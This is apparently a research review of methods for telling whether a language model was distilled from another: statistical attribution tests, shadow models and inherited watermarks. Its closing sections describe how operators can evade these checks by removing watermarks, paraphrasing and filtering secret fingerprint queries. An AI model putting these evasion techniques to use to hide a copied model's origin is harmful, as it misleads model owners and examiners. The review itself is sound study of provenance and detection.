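Rawat and colleagues saved a small Qwen student after every 16 training examples, and the test could identify each of the three teachers as early as the 32nd example. It also worked when they sent the candidate teachers programming prompts, even though the students had trained on mathematics.

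The teacher was harder to identify when it had been given unusual instructions. In another experiment, a special template changed how Llama laid out its solutions, and four students were trained on them. The test identified Llama as the teacher for only two of the students. The researchers then showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's replies before asking for its own, so that all the candidates would write in a similar format. With this change, the test identified Llama for three of the four.

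### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

The test so far always names somebody. To decide whether distillation from any of the candidates took place, Rawat and colleagues use the margin:

margin = highest average score − second-highest average score

In the invented example, the margin is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If A were missing from the list and a third candidate, C, scored 0.02, the margin would be 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. A real teacher should stand out from the other candidates, so the examiner needs a threshold between margins like these. The researchers set this threshold using students whose teachers were known. They count a model as distilled only if its margin is significantly above the threshold on both sets of prompts and both sets point to the same teacher.

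Each student model was tested twice, once with its real teacher among the candidates and once without. In the second test, naming any candidate counted as a false positive.

| Real teacher | Detected when on the list | False calls, with this teacher's other students used to set the threshold | False calls, with none of this teacher's students used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
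| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The test therefore missed six students whose teacher it could identify correctly when the teacher was known to be on the list. All six were trained on Llama's replies. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and their students were trained on that working. Llama's replies had no such working, and the margins for its students were small.

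This difference also explains why a new teacher causes false attributions. A threshold that suits Llama's small margins is too low for students of reasoning models. When GPT-OSS was missing from the list, Qwen3 was the only candidate that wrote out its reasoning, so that alone may have made it stand out.

With a new teacher, the test still detected 13 of 19 students but produced five false positives, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6. With a familiar teacher, it produced no false positives, but 19 cases are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as about 15%.

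Neither figure measures how often the test would wrongly flag a model that wasn't distilled from any other. Every model in the table was distilled from some teacher, and the "innocent" cases were students whose teacher was missing from the list. Independent models, which the experiment left out, can also resemble a chatbot for reasons other than distillation.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

Rawat and colleagues also tested seven published models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Six were DeepSeek's own distillations, and the seventh, s1.1-32B, came from an academic project. Given ten candidate teachers, including three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3, the test identified R1 as the teacher of all seven.

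Deciding whether distillation had occurred was again harder. The best threshold for the 19 controlled students gave the right answer in only 15 of 28 cases, which is close to chance. When the researchers instead set each model's threshold using the other six, they detected six of the seven, and they made no false calls when they removed R1 from the list. An examiner would therefore want several known students of the alleged teacher. DeepSeek has published students of R1, but few developers of closed models have published students of theirs.

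The result depended on having R1's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, they did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. R1's replies to one set of prompts averaged about 5,100 words, and the final answer made up fewer than 300 of them, so most of what the students had learned from was missing.

This is a serious problem for outsiders, because some developers of closed models show only a summary of the reasoning or none. It is less serious for the teacher's owner, who can give an examiner the full reasoning. It may also matter less if the student wasn't trained on the reasoning. Llama's students had learned only from ordinary replies, and the test still identified their teacher correctly, although it usually couldn't establish that they had been distilled.

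### Unusual characters in o1 and o3

OpenAI's o1 and o3 use many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters that covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. A bullet point and many mathematical symbols lie outside it. Rawat and colleagues tested whether students pick up this habit. They scored o1's replies in their original form and again with each unusual character replaced by a code, so that "•" became "\u2022". A student of o1 should have grown used to the original characters, so the original replies should get the higher score:

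gap = score on the original replies − score on the coded replies

Four students that the researchers trained on o1's replies had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. Nine Llama and Gemma models with no expected link to o1 had gaps between −0.073 and 0.037. The two groups didn't overlap, but three of the nine Llama and Gemma models had gaps significantly above zero, so the size of the gap is more informative than its p-value.

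DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap that distillation from o1 produced in the known students, which is a reason for caution. The choice of reference model may explain the difference. For the known students, the reference was the same model just before training, whereas for R1 it was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model. R1's gap could therefore include any improvement in handling unusual characters, whether or not it came from o1. GPT-OSS-120B's gap also depended heavily on the reference. It was 0.83 against GPT-2 XL and 0.32 against its smaller sibling, GPT-OSS-20B.

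Rawat and colleagues treat the gap as a cue, not as sufficient evidence on its own. They used only 100 prompts, all from the same collection.

### Three models with undisclosed teachers

The same paper applies the main test to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown.

The most suggestive result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Compared with its preview version, QwQ-32B had moved closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to any other candidate on both sets of prompts. The dates are consistent with distillation from R1, which came out between Alibaba's release of the preview in November 2024 and the final model in March 2025. But a public dataset or a shared teacher that was not among the candidates could also explain the result.

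OpenAI's o1 and the preview version of QwQ ranked near the top for DeepSeek-R1. This is weaker evidence, because the reference was the same distant relative, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and the test didn't single out one teacher. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the question, employs one of the paper's authors and helped to fund the research.

R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers of GPT-OSS. OpenAI has published no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which they say is unlikely to be a reliable reference. GPT-OSS could also resemble R1 and QwQ because all three learned from o1's outputs. The ranking would then point to the wrong company, and o1 would score low because OpenAI doesn't publish its full reasoning.

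Rawat and colleagues call all three analyses preliminary and insufficient for definite conclusions. In each case, the candidates may have learned from one another.

### Doing without the earlier version

An examiner often has no earlier version of the suspect model to compare with, or has one but doesn't know whether it predates the distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT for this situation, a method that needs only text from the suspect and the candidate teachers.

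SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech and discards the 15% that best fit every candidate equally. It then measures the distance between the suspect's replies and each candidate's typical pattern. Some candidates write so conventionally that almost every model is close to them, so SCOUT also measures how far the other candidates are from each one:

Z = (suspect's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) ÷ standard deviation of the other candidates' distances

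Suppose the suspect's distance is 0.40 from A and 0.36 from B. The other candidates average 0.50 from A, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.38 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Z is then −2.0 for A and −0.5 for B. The suspect is closer to B, but its closeness to A is more unusual, so SCOUT selects A. The other candidates serve as the baseline, as the earlier version does in reference-based detection.

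The researchers compared the methods on twelve models that other groups had developed from two of DeepSeek's R1 distillations, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate. The table shows how many of the twelve each method attributed to R1 from ten candidates. The results were the same for both sets of mathematical prompts.

| Method | Mathematical prompts | Conversation prompts, first set | Conversation prompts, second set |
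|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based, with the version from before distillation | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Reference-based, with the version from just after distillation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech templates | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The second row shows the result of using a reference from the wrong date. If the earlier version used as the reference has already learned from R1, subtracting its loss removes the effect the examiner is looking for. On conversation prompts, the test failed even with the right reference. Later training wasn't the cause, because on each conversation set the test also missed R1 in at least one of the two original distillations.

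SCOUT can also return no teacher. In a controlled test much like Rawat and colleagues', it detected 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, and made no false calls when the real teacher was missing. When Jang and colleagues ran the reference-based test on the same students, it detected 11 of the mathematics students and 13 of the conversation students, with three and five false calls respectively. These results come from SCOUT's developers, and nobody else appears to have repeated them.

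SCOUT was also less accurate with a new teacher. On mathematics, its threshold alone gave the right answer in 74 of 76 cases when it had seen other students of the same teacher, and in 58 of 76 when it hadn't. Requiring both sets of prompts to agree prevented this drop in accuracy from producing false calls.

The syntactic patterns that SCOUT relies on often come from particular headings and phrases. Llama's most distinctive sequences came from headings such as "## Step 1", and Qwen3-8B's from variants of "let me". A model could pick up such phrases from many places, so a match may not identify one particular teacher. SCOUT also became much worse at naming the exact model when the list of candidates included close relatives of the teacher.

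### Training models for comparison

A teacher's owner can estimate what innocent and distilled models look like by making some of each. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same kind of questions. They call these shadow models. They then measured how well a suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions and combined the results into a single score. The p-value comes from comparing that score with those of the innocent shadow models:

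p = (1 + number of innocent models that score at least as high as the suspect) ÷ (number of innocent models + 1)

If the suspect outscores all 50, p is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. A smaller p-value would require more shadow models.

No single question separated the two groups well (the highest AUC was 0.67), but the combined scores separated them completely. Unlike the controlled tests of SCOUT and reference-based detection, this test includes models that didn't learn from the teacher at all.

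However, the conditions were very favourable. The examiner knew which questions the suspect had trained on, and the suspect shared its base model and training procedure with the shadow models. An owner that could tell which accounts belonged to the suspect's developer might know the questions from its logs, but it would seldom know the procedure. None of the innocent models had learned from a different reasoning model, so a low p-value doesn't rule out another teacher with a similar style. Making 100 models of the size that leading companies sell would also be extremely expensive.

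### Expert routing and image models

In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of distillation in how a mixture-of-experts model routes each token to a few of its many small networks, called experts. They recorded which experts a model used for each kind of task and which it tended to use together, expecting a student to inherit some of these patterns from its teacher.

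R1's routing can't be seen from its text alone, so researchers trained a smaller mixture-of-experts model to imitate R1's replies to 280 prompts and examined that model's routing instead. They then compared it with nine pairs of students. Both students in a pair trained on the same subject, but only one learned from R1, and the test had to identify that student.

The headline accuracy of 94% is an average across four groups of subjects. The test was right for eight of the nine pairs, and for all nine when the researchers also trained imitators of the students. Sun and colleagues' style classifier, the comparison method, was right for seven, so the test's advantage is one or two pairs.

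An imitator learns only from text, so any signature in its routing must come from that text. The method is therefore an indirect and laborious way of measuring output, at least when the examiner can't see the real routing. R1 was the only teacher, so the experiment can't show whether routing would distinguish a student of R1 from a student of another reasoning model.

For image models, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, address the problem of finding good test inputs when the training data is secret. Their method needs the student's weights but only ordinary access to the teacher. For models that classify images, it works as follows:

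1. Train a generator to produce artificial images that the student classifies confidently and that resemble its training data, judging by statistics stored in its weights.
2. Show the images to the student and to every candidate teacher.
3. Name the candidate whose output probabilities are closest to the student's.

With 100 artificial images, this method picked the right teacher from four candidates for 87% of students on a simple set of images, and from three candidates for 75% on a harder set. For models that generate pictures from text, the researchers left the prompt empty and compared the pictures. With 50 or more pictures from each model, they picked the right teacher for all ten published students.

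Their experiments also show how weak distillation can escape detection. The image classifiers learned partly from correct labels and partly from the teacher:

training loss = (1 − λ) × error on the correct labels + λ × difference from the teacher

When λ was below 0.5, a student could be as close to an independently trained model of the same design as to its teacher, and the method failed. The same problem may arise with language models if a teacher's replies make up a small part of their training data. These classifiers also had an advantage over most students of commercial language models because they learned from the teacher's probabilities and not just its chosen answers.

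### Several teachers and reinforcement learning

Most of these tests assume the student imitated a single teacher, but a developer may collect replies from several models. The margin in reference-based detection is then a poor measure. For example, teachers A and B might have average scores of 0.20 and 0.18 for a student that learned equally from both. Both scores are high, but the margin is only 0.02, so the test would probably report no distillation. SCOUT's decision rule has the same weakness because it also compares the two best candidates.

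Measuring each teacher separately may help when a model has more than one. Jang and colleagues examined Dream-7B, whose developers had trained it on replies from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After that training, it had moved closer to both, relative to the average of the other candidates. But the researchers already knew which two teachers to look for, and such movement is harder to interpret without knowing that. Rawat and colleagues say it is unclear which model their method would identify if one writes the replies and another rewrites them before training.

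Reinforcement learning after distillation seems to do little to hide the teacher. Ten of the twelve descendants of R1's students had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without seeing any more of R1's text, and SCOUT still attributed all of them to R1. Further fine-tuning on another model's replies can hide it more effectively. Jang and colleagues found that this could make the earlier teacher impossible to recover, so failing to find a teacher doesn't show that there wasn't one.

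Developers can also distill a model through reinforcement learning. A developer has its own model write several answers, asks a rival's model to grade them, and trains its own model to produce answers that get high grades. The student learns the rival model's judgements without seeing any of its prose. Li and colleagues leave detecting this kind of distillation to future work. These tests might find little evidence of it, although the rival's logs would still contain the grading requests.

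## Can a developer plant a mark that its imitators inherit?

A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked text often picks up a trace of the watermark, and the teacher's owner can test for that trace with a secret key. The trace is easiest to find if the owner has the student's weights or knows which of the teacher's replies the student's developer collected. If the owner has only the student's ordinary replies, the tests usually need a large share of the student's training data to be watermarked, and later training can hide the trace.

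### Why a planted mark is different evidence

A watermark removes much of the need to sample other models to estimate how often an innocent one would match. The developer draws a random key that influences which of several suitable words the model uses at each point. A model that never learned from the marked text should match that key no better than any other random key, so the developer can calculate the chance of a coincidental match, or measure it by testing the suspect model against unused decoy keys.

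Shared data or training methods can't make one model match another's key unless the shared text itself carries the mark.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model writes each token, the software does the following:

1. Put the previous token and the secret key through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
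2. Use that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list (a quarter of all tokens, for example) and a red list.
3. Add a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, and convert the scores into probabilities.
4. Draw the next token as usual.

With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If the green tokens together had half of the probability, they now have 88%. But if a single red token had 99.9%, as "Obama" might after "Barack", the green tokens' share rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%, and the model still picks the red token almost every time. The mark is therefore faint where there is little choice of wording, as in much computer code.

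Checking a text requires the key but not the model. The examiner rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a passage of 36 tokens had 28 green ones, while unmarked text would have 9 on average:

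z = (28 − 9) ÷ √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 7.3

They put the chance of this at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, using an approximation that understates probabilities this small. An exact calculation gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still negligible.

Commercial developers have begun to use subtler marks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The method uses a key and the few preceding words, instead of a random number, to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey", and it doesn't favour any word overall. Anthropic introduced the mark to comply with the EU AI Act, but a student model might still inherit it.

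### Radioactive text

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a green-list mark passes to a student. "Radioactive" means that marked text leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned a first-generation Llama model on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% marked text.

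The ordinary watermark detector works poorly on the student's writing. In this experiment, each pair of preceding tokens had its own green list, and a student can learn only the lists for pairs that occur in its training data. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that the teacher's marked text was likely to contain. The table shows the smallest share of marked data they could detect.

| What the owner knows about the training data | Access to the student | Marked share | p-value |
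|---|---|---|---|
| Which replies the student's developer collected | Weights | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Which replies the student's developer collected | Replies only | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Only the likely kind of text | Weights | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Only the likely kind of text | Replies only | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The first two rows might apply to an owner with good logs. The last row is more realistic if the imitator's developer spread its requests over many anonymous accounts.

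The prompts in the test contained marked text, and a model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt, so these p-values are reliable only if the test excludes those repetitions. When the researchers counted them, a model that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded them, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of such a model. An examiner who skipped this step could accuse an innocent developer on evidence that seems overwhelming.

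Further training weakens the trace. For a student trained on 10% marked data, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, even when the tester had access to the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had already found that models can learn to produce watermarked text but lose the ability when fine-tuned on normal text.

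The trace also fades if each green list depends on more of the preceding tokens, because the student sees each combination of tokens less often. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, scored students' writing in batches of a million tokens. The median p-value was about 10⁻²³ when the green list depended on two preceding tokens, and 0.14 when it depended on three. The SynthID-Text watermark was already undetectable when it depended on two preceding tokens.

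### Imitators who try to remove the mark

Pan and colleagues also tested three ways of removing an inherited mark. They used two students, two kinds of watermark and one teacher, GLM-4-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. With one green-list mark, 30,000 tokens from an untreated student gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸. The least effective method left it at 10⁻⁷, still strong evidence of the mark. The other two raised it to 0.01 and 0.74, and kept it above 0.01 in every other setting tested. With one of these two methods, the student still performed about as well on benchmarks as a student that had kept the mark. Marks could also interfere with one another when a student learned from several marked teachers.

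*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its tests, marks written into a model's reasoning remained detectable after all three countermeasures. It argues that any countermeasure strong enough to weaken the marks much also ruins the reasoning that the imitator wanted. But different countermeasures succeeded in Pan and colleagues' experiments, and we can infer little about those from the failure of these three.

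### A test that doesn't count words

A newer test does much better with replies alone. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, compare the overall effect that marked text has on training:

1. Have the teacher answer a set of questions under the true key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys.
2. For each set of answers, calculate the direction in which training on them would push the weights of a small, fixed model.
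3. Do the same with the suspect's answers to similar questions.
4. Remove the directions that answers from unmarked models have in common, since these mostly reflect the subject.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the true key ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000. The researchers tested this on 1,200 students with 24 designs, all trained on mathematical reasoning from a marked DeepSeek model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the mark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45% when it depended on the longest. The replies-only test from 2024 detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

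The test still has severe limits. With the longest stretch, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training data carried the mark, and it detected more than nine in ten students only when the share reached about 75%. The questions also have to resemble those in the students' training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 83% of students with such questions, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general chat. After the students were fine-tuned further on unmarked reasoning, it detected only 1% of them. A test that used their weights and original training texts still detected 95%, so the trace had survived, but detecting it took access that an outsider wouldn't have.

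### Choosing words that a student will learn

An ordinary green list gives every green token the same boost, including tokens that a student is unlikely to adopt. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, concentrate the boost where it should affect the student most. (They call the result a fingerprint, but it is a watermark in the sense used here.) The owner doesn't know what the student will look like, so a small stand-in model takes its place. The adjustment to each token is:

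Δ = q × (1 − L) for a green token, and Δ = −q × L for a red one

Here q is the token's probability under the stand-in model and L is the combined probability of all the green tokens. Suppose the stand-in model assigns probabilities to four words, and the two green ones have a combined probability of 0.6.

| Next word | List | Stand-in's probability | Ordinary boost | New adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
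| total | Green | 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 |
| sum | Red | 0.3 | 0 | −0.18 |
| amount | Green | 0.1 | 1 | +0.04 |
| result | Red | 0.1 | 0 | −0.06 |

The software multiplies the adjustments by a chosen strength and adds them to the teacher's scores. An ordinary green list promotes "amount" and "total" equally, while the new method promotes "total" five times as much as "amount". The formula comes from estimating how training on each word would change the stand-in's preference for green words.

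To test a suspect, the owner measures the share g of green tokens that it chooses across n different contexts. A cautious p-value is:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

If half of all tokens are green and the suspect model chooses green 52% of the time, the p-value is 0.45 with 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 with 10,000.

On school mathematics problems, the method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list that reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. In the most realistic test, the student came from a different model family than the stand-in, and the examiner saw only the student's replies. The new method detected 55% of 100 marked students and flagged none of 100 unmarked ones, while the ordinary green list detected 24%. The researchers chose the detection thresholds after seeing the results, so an examiner should expect somewhat more false positives in practice.

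Marking substantially reduced the teacher's accuracy. The mark that exposed 55% of students left the teacher with 67% accuracy on these problems, while a weaker mark left it with about 80% and a much stronger one with about 40%. Few developers would accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only replies to accounts suspected of distillation, but the student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the evidence weakens as the marked share falls.

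### A mark in how the model behaves

Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, put the mark in a model's manner rather than its word choice. They use a hidden system prompt to instruct the teacher to end its replies with a follow-up question, such as one about what the user is trying to achieve. In a first experiment, a small Qwen student trained on these replies ended 99.6% of its replies with a question mark, versus 5.1% for a student trained on ordinary replies.

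They then trained 63 student models from three families on replies from a Llama model. When they told the teacher to ask a question in every reply, Gemma students asked one at 88.9% of the teacher's rate, OLMo students at 80.9% and Qwen students at 45.2%. The students also picked up two fainter marks, the same kind of question and a phrase such as "Worth noting:", although each appeared in only about a fifth of the training replies. In a study with 20 people, the average ratings of marked and ordinary replies differed by at most 0.22 points.

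This kind of mark doesn't depend on exact wording, so it might survive changes that would erase a green list. Yang and colleagues reworded the users' prompts, which affected the students very unevenly. They left rewriting the teacher's replies to future work.

As evidence, the habit is closer to a natural fingerprint than to a keyed watermark, because the test counts how often a suspect asks questions, and a developer may teach its assistant to ask them for ordinary reasons. The students here all started as base models, which rarely have the habit. For a commercial assistant, an examiner would again need to know how often unrelated models have it too.

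### Marks that survive theft

Most of these marks come from the software that chooses tokens, not from the weights. A thief who runs stolen weights with other software therefore produces unmarked text. Some researchers have put the mark in the weights instead. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models and also tests whether a student of the stolen model inherits the mark. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of texts from students of two marked teachers, and 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from students of the same teachers without the mark. This control is unusually good because the students differed only in whether their teacher carried the mark.

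Other results are weaker. In *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a student trained on a marked teacher's token probabilities clearly inherited the mark, but the evidence was weaker for a student trained on text alone, with p-values of 0.01 to 0.04. *MarkTune* (2025) found strong inheritance between two models of identical design, again using token probabilities, and describes creating a mark that no training can remove as an open problem.

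### The price of marking every reply

Marks like Claude's avoid most of the loss of quality. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, had people compare 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers in five languages and found no perceptible difference. Their method does make replies less varied. In the scheme it builds on, the same prompt and key always produce the same reply, so TextSeal alternates between two keys at random to restore some variation.

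An owner could test a suspect model against 1,000 watermark keys and claim the best match as its own, and on average one key would reach a p-value of 0.001 by luck. A credible owner would deposit its key with an independent party before using it. It would also have to keep every old key, since a student model may have learned from text several years old. Someone who steals the key can forge marked text, and *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that a model trained on marked text could produce forgeries without the key.

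A watermark can't help with text that a developer released before adopting it. Anthropic made its distillation accusations in February 2026, six months before it announced Claude's mark, so the mark can't settle them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 as supported, but that support applies only to new replies.

Marked text will also spread to people who never queried the model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own releases could mark them. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too little of the mark to detect, but a translation carries the full mark. Once such texts are on the web, any developer may train on them.

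A small amount of marked text probably wouldn't trigger the tests that use only replies, since these need at least a tenth of the training data to carry the mark. Tests with access to the weights can detect much smaller shares, so they are more likely to pick up innocent contamination. A developer that fine-tunes on a public collection of Claude's replies could test positive on either kind without having used Claude. Anthropic's mark contains no information about the customer, so a match can't show who collected the text. A separate key for each suspected account would narrow this down, unless the account's owner had published the replies.

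## How well do these signatures withstand deliberate evasion?

Style is easy to disguise. Untrained people can hide their style from stylometric software in about an hour, and a small language model can rewrite one company's summaries so that classifiers usually attribute them to another's. Most of the secret prompts that owners use to recognise copies of their models also fail if a copy's operator knows how the method works. Tests that depend on a model's weights are harder to evade, though an operator can still evade some of them.

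### People who disguise their writing

For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept the 45 who followed the instructions. Each person supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as essays and reports, then wrote 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. Finally, they read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their day in McCarthy's style. Few knew anything about stylometry, and none earned more than five dollars.

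The researchers tried to identify the writers with three programs. One used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length. Another used the words a writer chose when many synonyms were available, and the third combined 557 features. Each program chose among 5 to 40 people. The best accuracy on undisguised writing was over 95%. On the disguised passages, accuracy fell to about chance, although the program with 557 features stayed slightly above it.

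Imitation also fooled the programs, which attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy when the researchers added him to the candidates. The program with 557 features was about half as likely as the others to make this mistake. Many people had imitated him by using shorter sentences and plainer words. These features are easy to change, and the nine-measure program relied on them heavily.

The disguises probably worked less well than these results suggest. Nobody described their neighbourhood in their normal style for comparison, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the change of subject and genre.

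Machine translation did little to hide authorship at the time. After Brennan and colleagues translated passages into German or Japanese and back, the synonym program still identified the author at least 80% of the time, compared with 84.5% before. The translations also often garbled the meaning. Current language models translate far better, so the result is little evidence of how well they could hide an author's style.

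A few changes may be enough to mislead a test that counts common words. In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, Kacmarcik and Gamon experimented on the *Federalist Papers* and found that 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to move the attribution from Madison to Hamilton. But they altered the word counts directly, whereas a forger would have to edit the text itself and keep the sentences readable.

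An examiner can also look for signs of disguise. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes an experiment on an early collection by Brennan and Greenstadt, in which software correctly flagged five of six deceptive documents (83%) but also flagged six of 28 honest ones (21%). That gives a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is weak evidence even before allowing for the tiny sample. If one document in 20 is deceptive, only about 17% of the flagged documents will be. Detecting a disguise also doesn't identify who wrote the document.

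### What a model's operator can change

A company that wants to hide a model's origin can alter the text users see, the prompts that reach the model, its training data or its weights. The figures below come from different experiments, so they can't show which change works best.

| What the operator changes | Signals affected | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed text | Word choice, layout, watermarks in the text | Full paraphrasing cut Modarres and colleagues' accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9%; a paraphrased watermark went undetected in 43% to 65% of texts | Some loss of meaning |
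| Prompts | Replies to unusual test queries | Filtering blocked almost all test queries in three schemes | Little or none on benchmarks |
| Training data | Habits and watermarks inherited from a teacher | Two of Pan and colleagues' three methods left at most a faint watermark | With one of them, almost none |
| Weights | Inherited quirks, signatures of the final layers | Ordinary changes hid 2% to 19% of derived models from LLMPrint | Often a serious loss of ability in the models it missed |

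*WoE Wrote It?* tested a watermark by having a Qwen model paraphrase marked texts from two other models. The detector caught 34.9% of one model's paraphrased texts and 57.0% of the other's. The paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Two answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13, so the paraphrases kept much of the content. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts, so paraphrasing caused many misses but few false alarms.

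Much smaller edits can defeat software that only has to tell AI-written text from human writing. Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) report in *T5-CSBoost* that light paraphrasing, word swaps and character changes significantly reduce many detectors' accuracy.

The loss of quality matters because somebody who copies a model usually wants its abilities. A developer could have another model rewrite every reply, but if the rewriting model must be as good as the copied one, there is little reason to copy. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) excludes such rewriting from its experiments for this reason. However, the experiments on imitating commercial models described below suggest that a much smaller model may be enough for simple tasks. A weak rewriter is more likely to introduce errors into a long mathematical argument.

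### Ten schemes against an informed operator

Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes that let an owner recognise its model by sending secret queries and checking the replies. They assumed that the operator of the copied model had its weights and knew how the scheme worked, but didn't know the secret queries. The operator also had to keep the model useful to ordinary customers.

Nine of the ten schemes failed almost completely. Between 94% and 100% of their secret queries no longer produced a reply that the owner could recognise, compared with 65% for the tenth. Evasion usually lowered the model's scores on tests of mathematics, science, factual recall and following instructions by less than 10% of their original value, and often by less than 5%.

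The attacks exploited four weaknesses:

- **Exact replies:** six schemes teach the model a fixed reply to each secret query, and a seventh partly relies on this. The owner's check fails if the operator disturbs that reply.
- **Overconfidence:** a model is often unusually certain of a reply it has memorised, so the operator can tell which replies to disturb.
- **Unnatural queries:** some queries are strings of gibberish that real customers would hardly ever send.
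- **Shared patterns:** if the secret replies have statistical habits in common, those habits can also appear in ordinary replies, where the operator can learn them.

Most of the schemes' developers tested whether their marks survived ordinary fine-tuning, but these tests are little evidence that the marks can withstand an opponent. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on legal documents isn't trying to remove the mark and may barely disturb it. An opponent can target whatever the owner checks, without changing the weights at all. RoFL, for example, was designed to survive fine-tuning, but its queries are gibberish, and the operator used a small language model to detect and block all of them with no loss on the benchmarks.

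Training a mark strongly enough to survive fine-tuning can make it easier to attack, because the model's high confidence in the secret reply can reveal it. According to Nasery and colleagues, developers can't fix this just by training the mark less. The model may forget a weakly learned reply during later training.

The attack's success rate depends partly on how the owner checks the replies. With the FPEdit scheme, the operator defeated every query when the owner required the secret answer to come first. When the owner accepted that answer anywhere in the reply, the operator defeated about 90% of queries and lost about 10% of the model's performance. The EditMF scheme plants facts about invented novels. When the owner asked each question in several ways, the attack worked on about 95% of queries for a Qwen model and about 70% for a Llama model.

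An owner can still have strong evidence against a suspect model when many queries fail. The tenth scheme plants a green-list watermark in answers about a chosen subject, such as health. After the attack, about 35 of every 100 answers still had a p-value below 0.01, whereas an unmarked model should produce about one. An owner who could ask 100 questions would have very strong evidence. The operator might do better to work out the subject and have the model refuse to discuss it.

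A closely related scheme has done well in its developers' own tests. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), the mark remained detectable in all three models after fine-tuning, system prompt changes and paraphrasing. Two older schemes succeeded in at most 40% of checks after the same fine-tuning, so even their resistance to ordinary changes depended on the training data. But these tests used a general list of alterations. The attack that weakened the tenth scheme was a harder test because outsiders designed it for that particular kind of mark.

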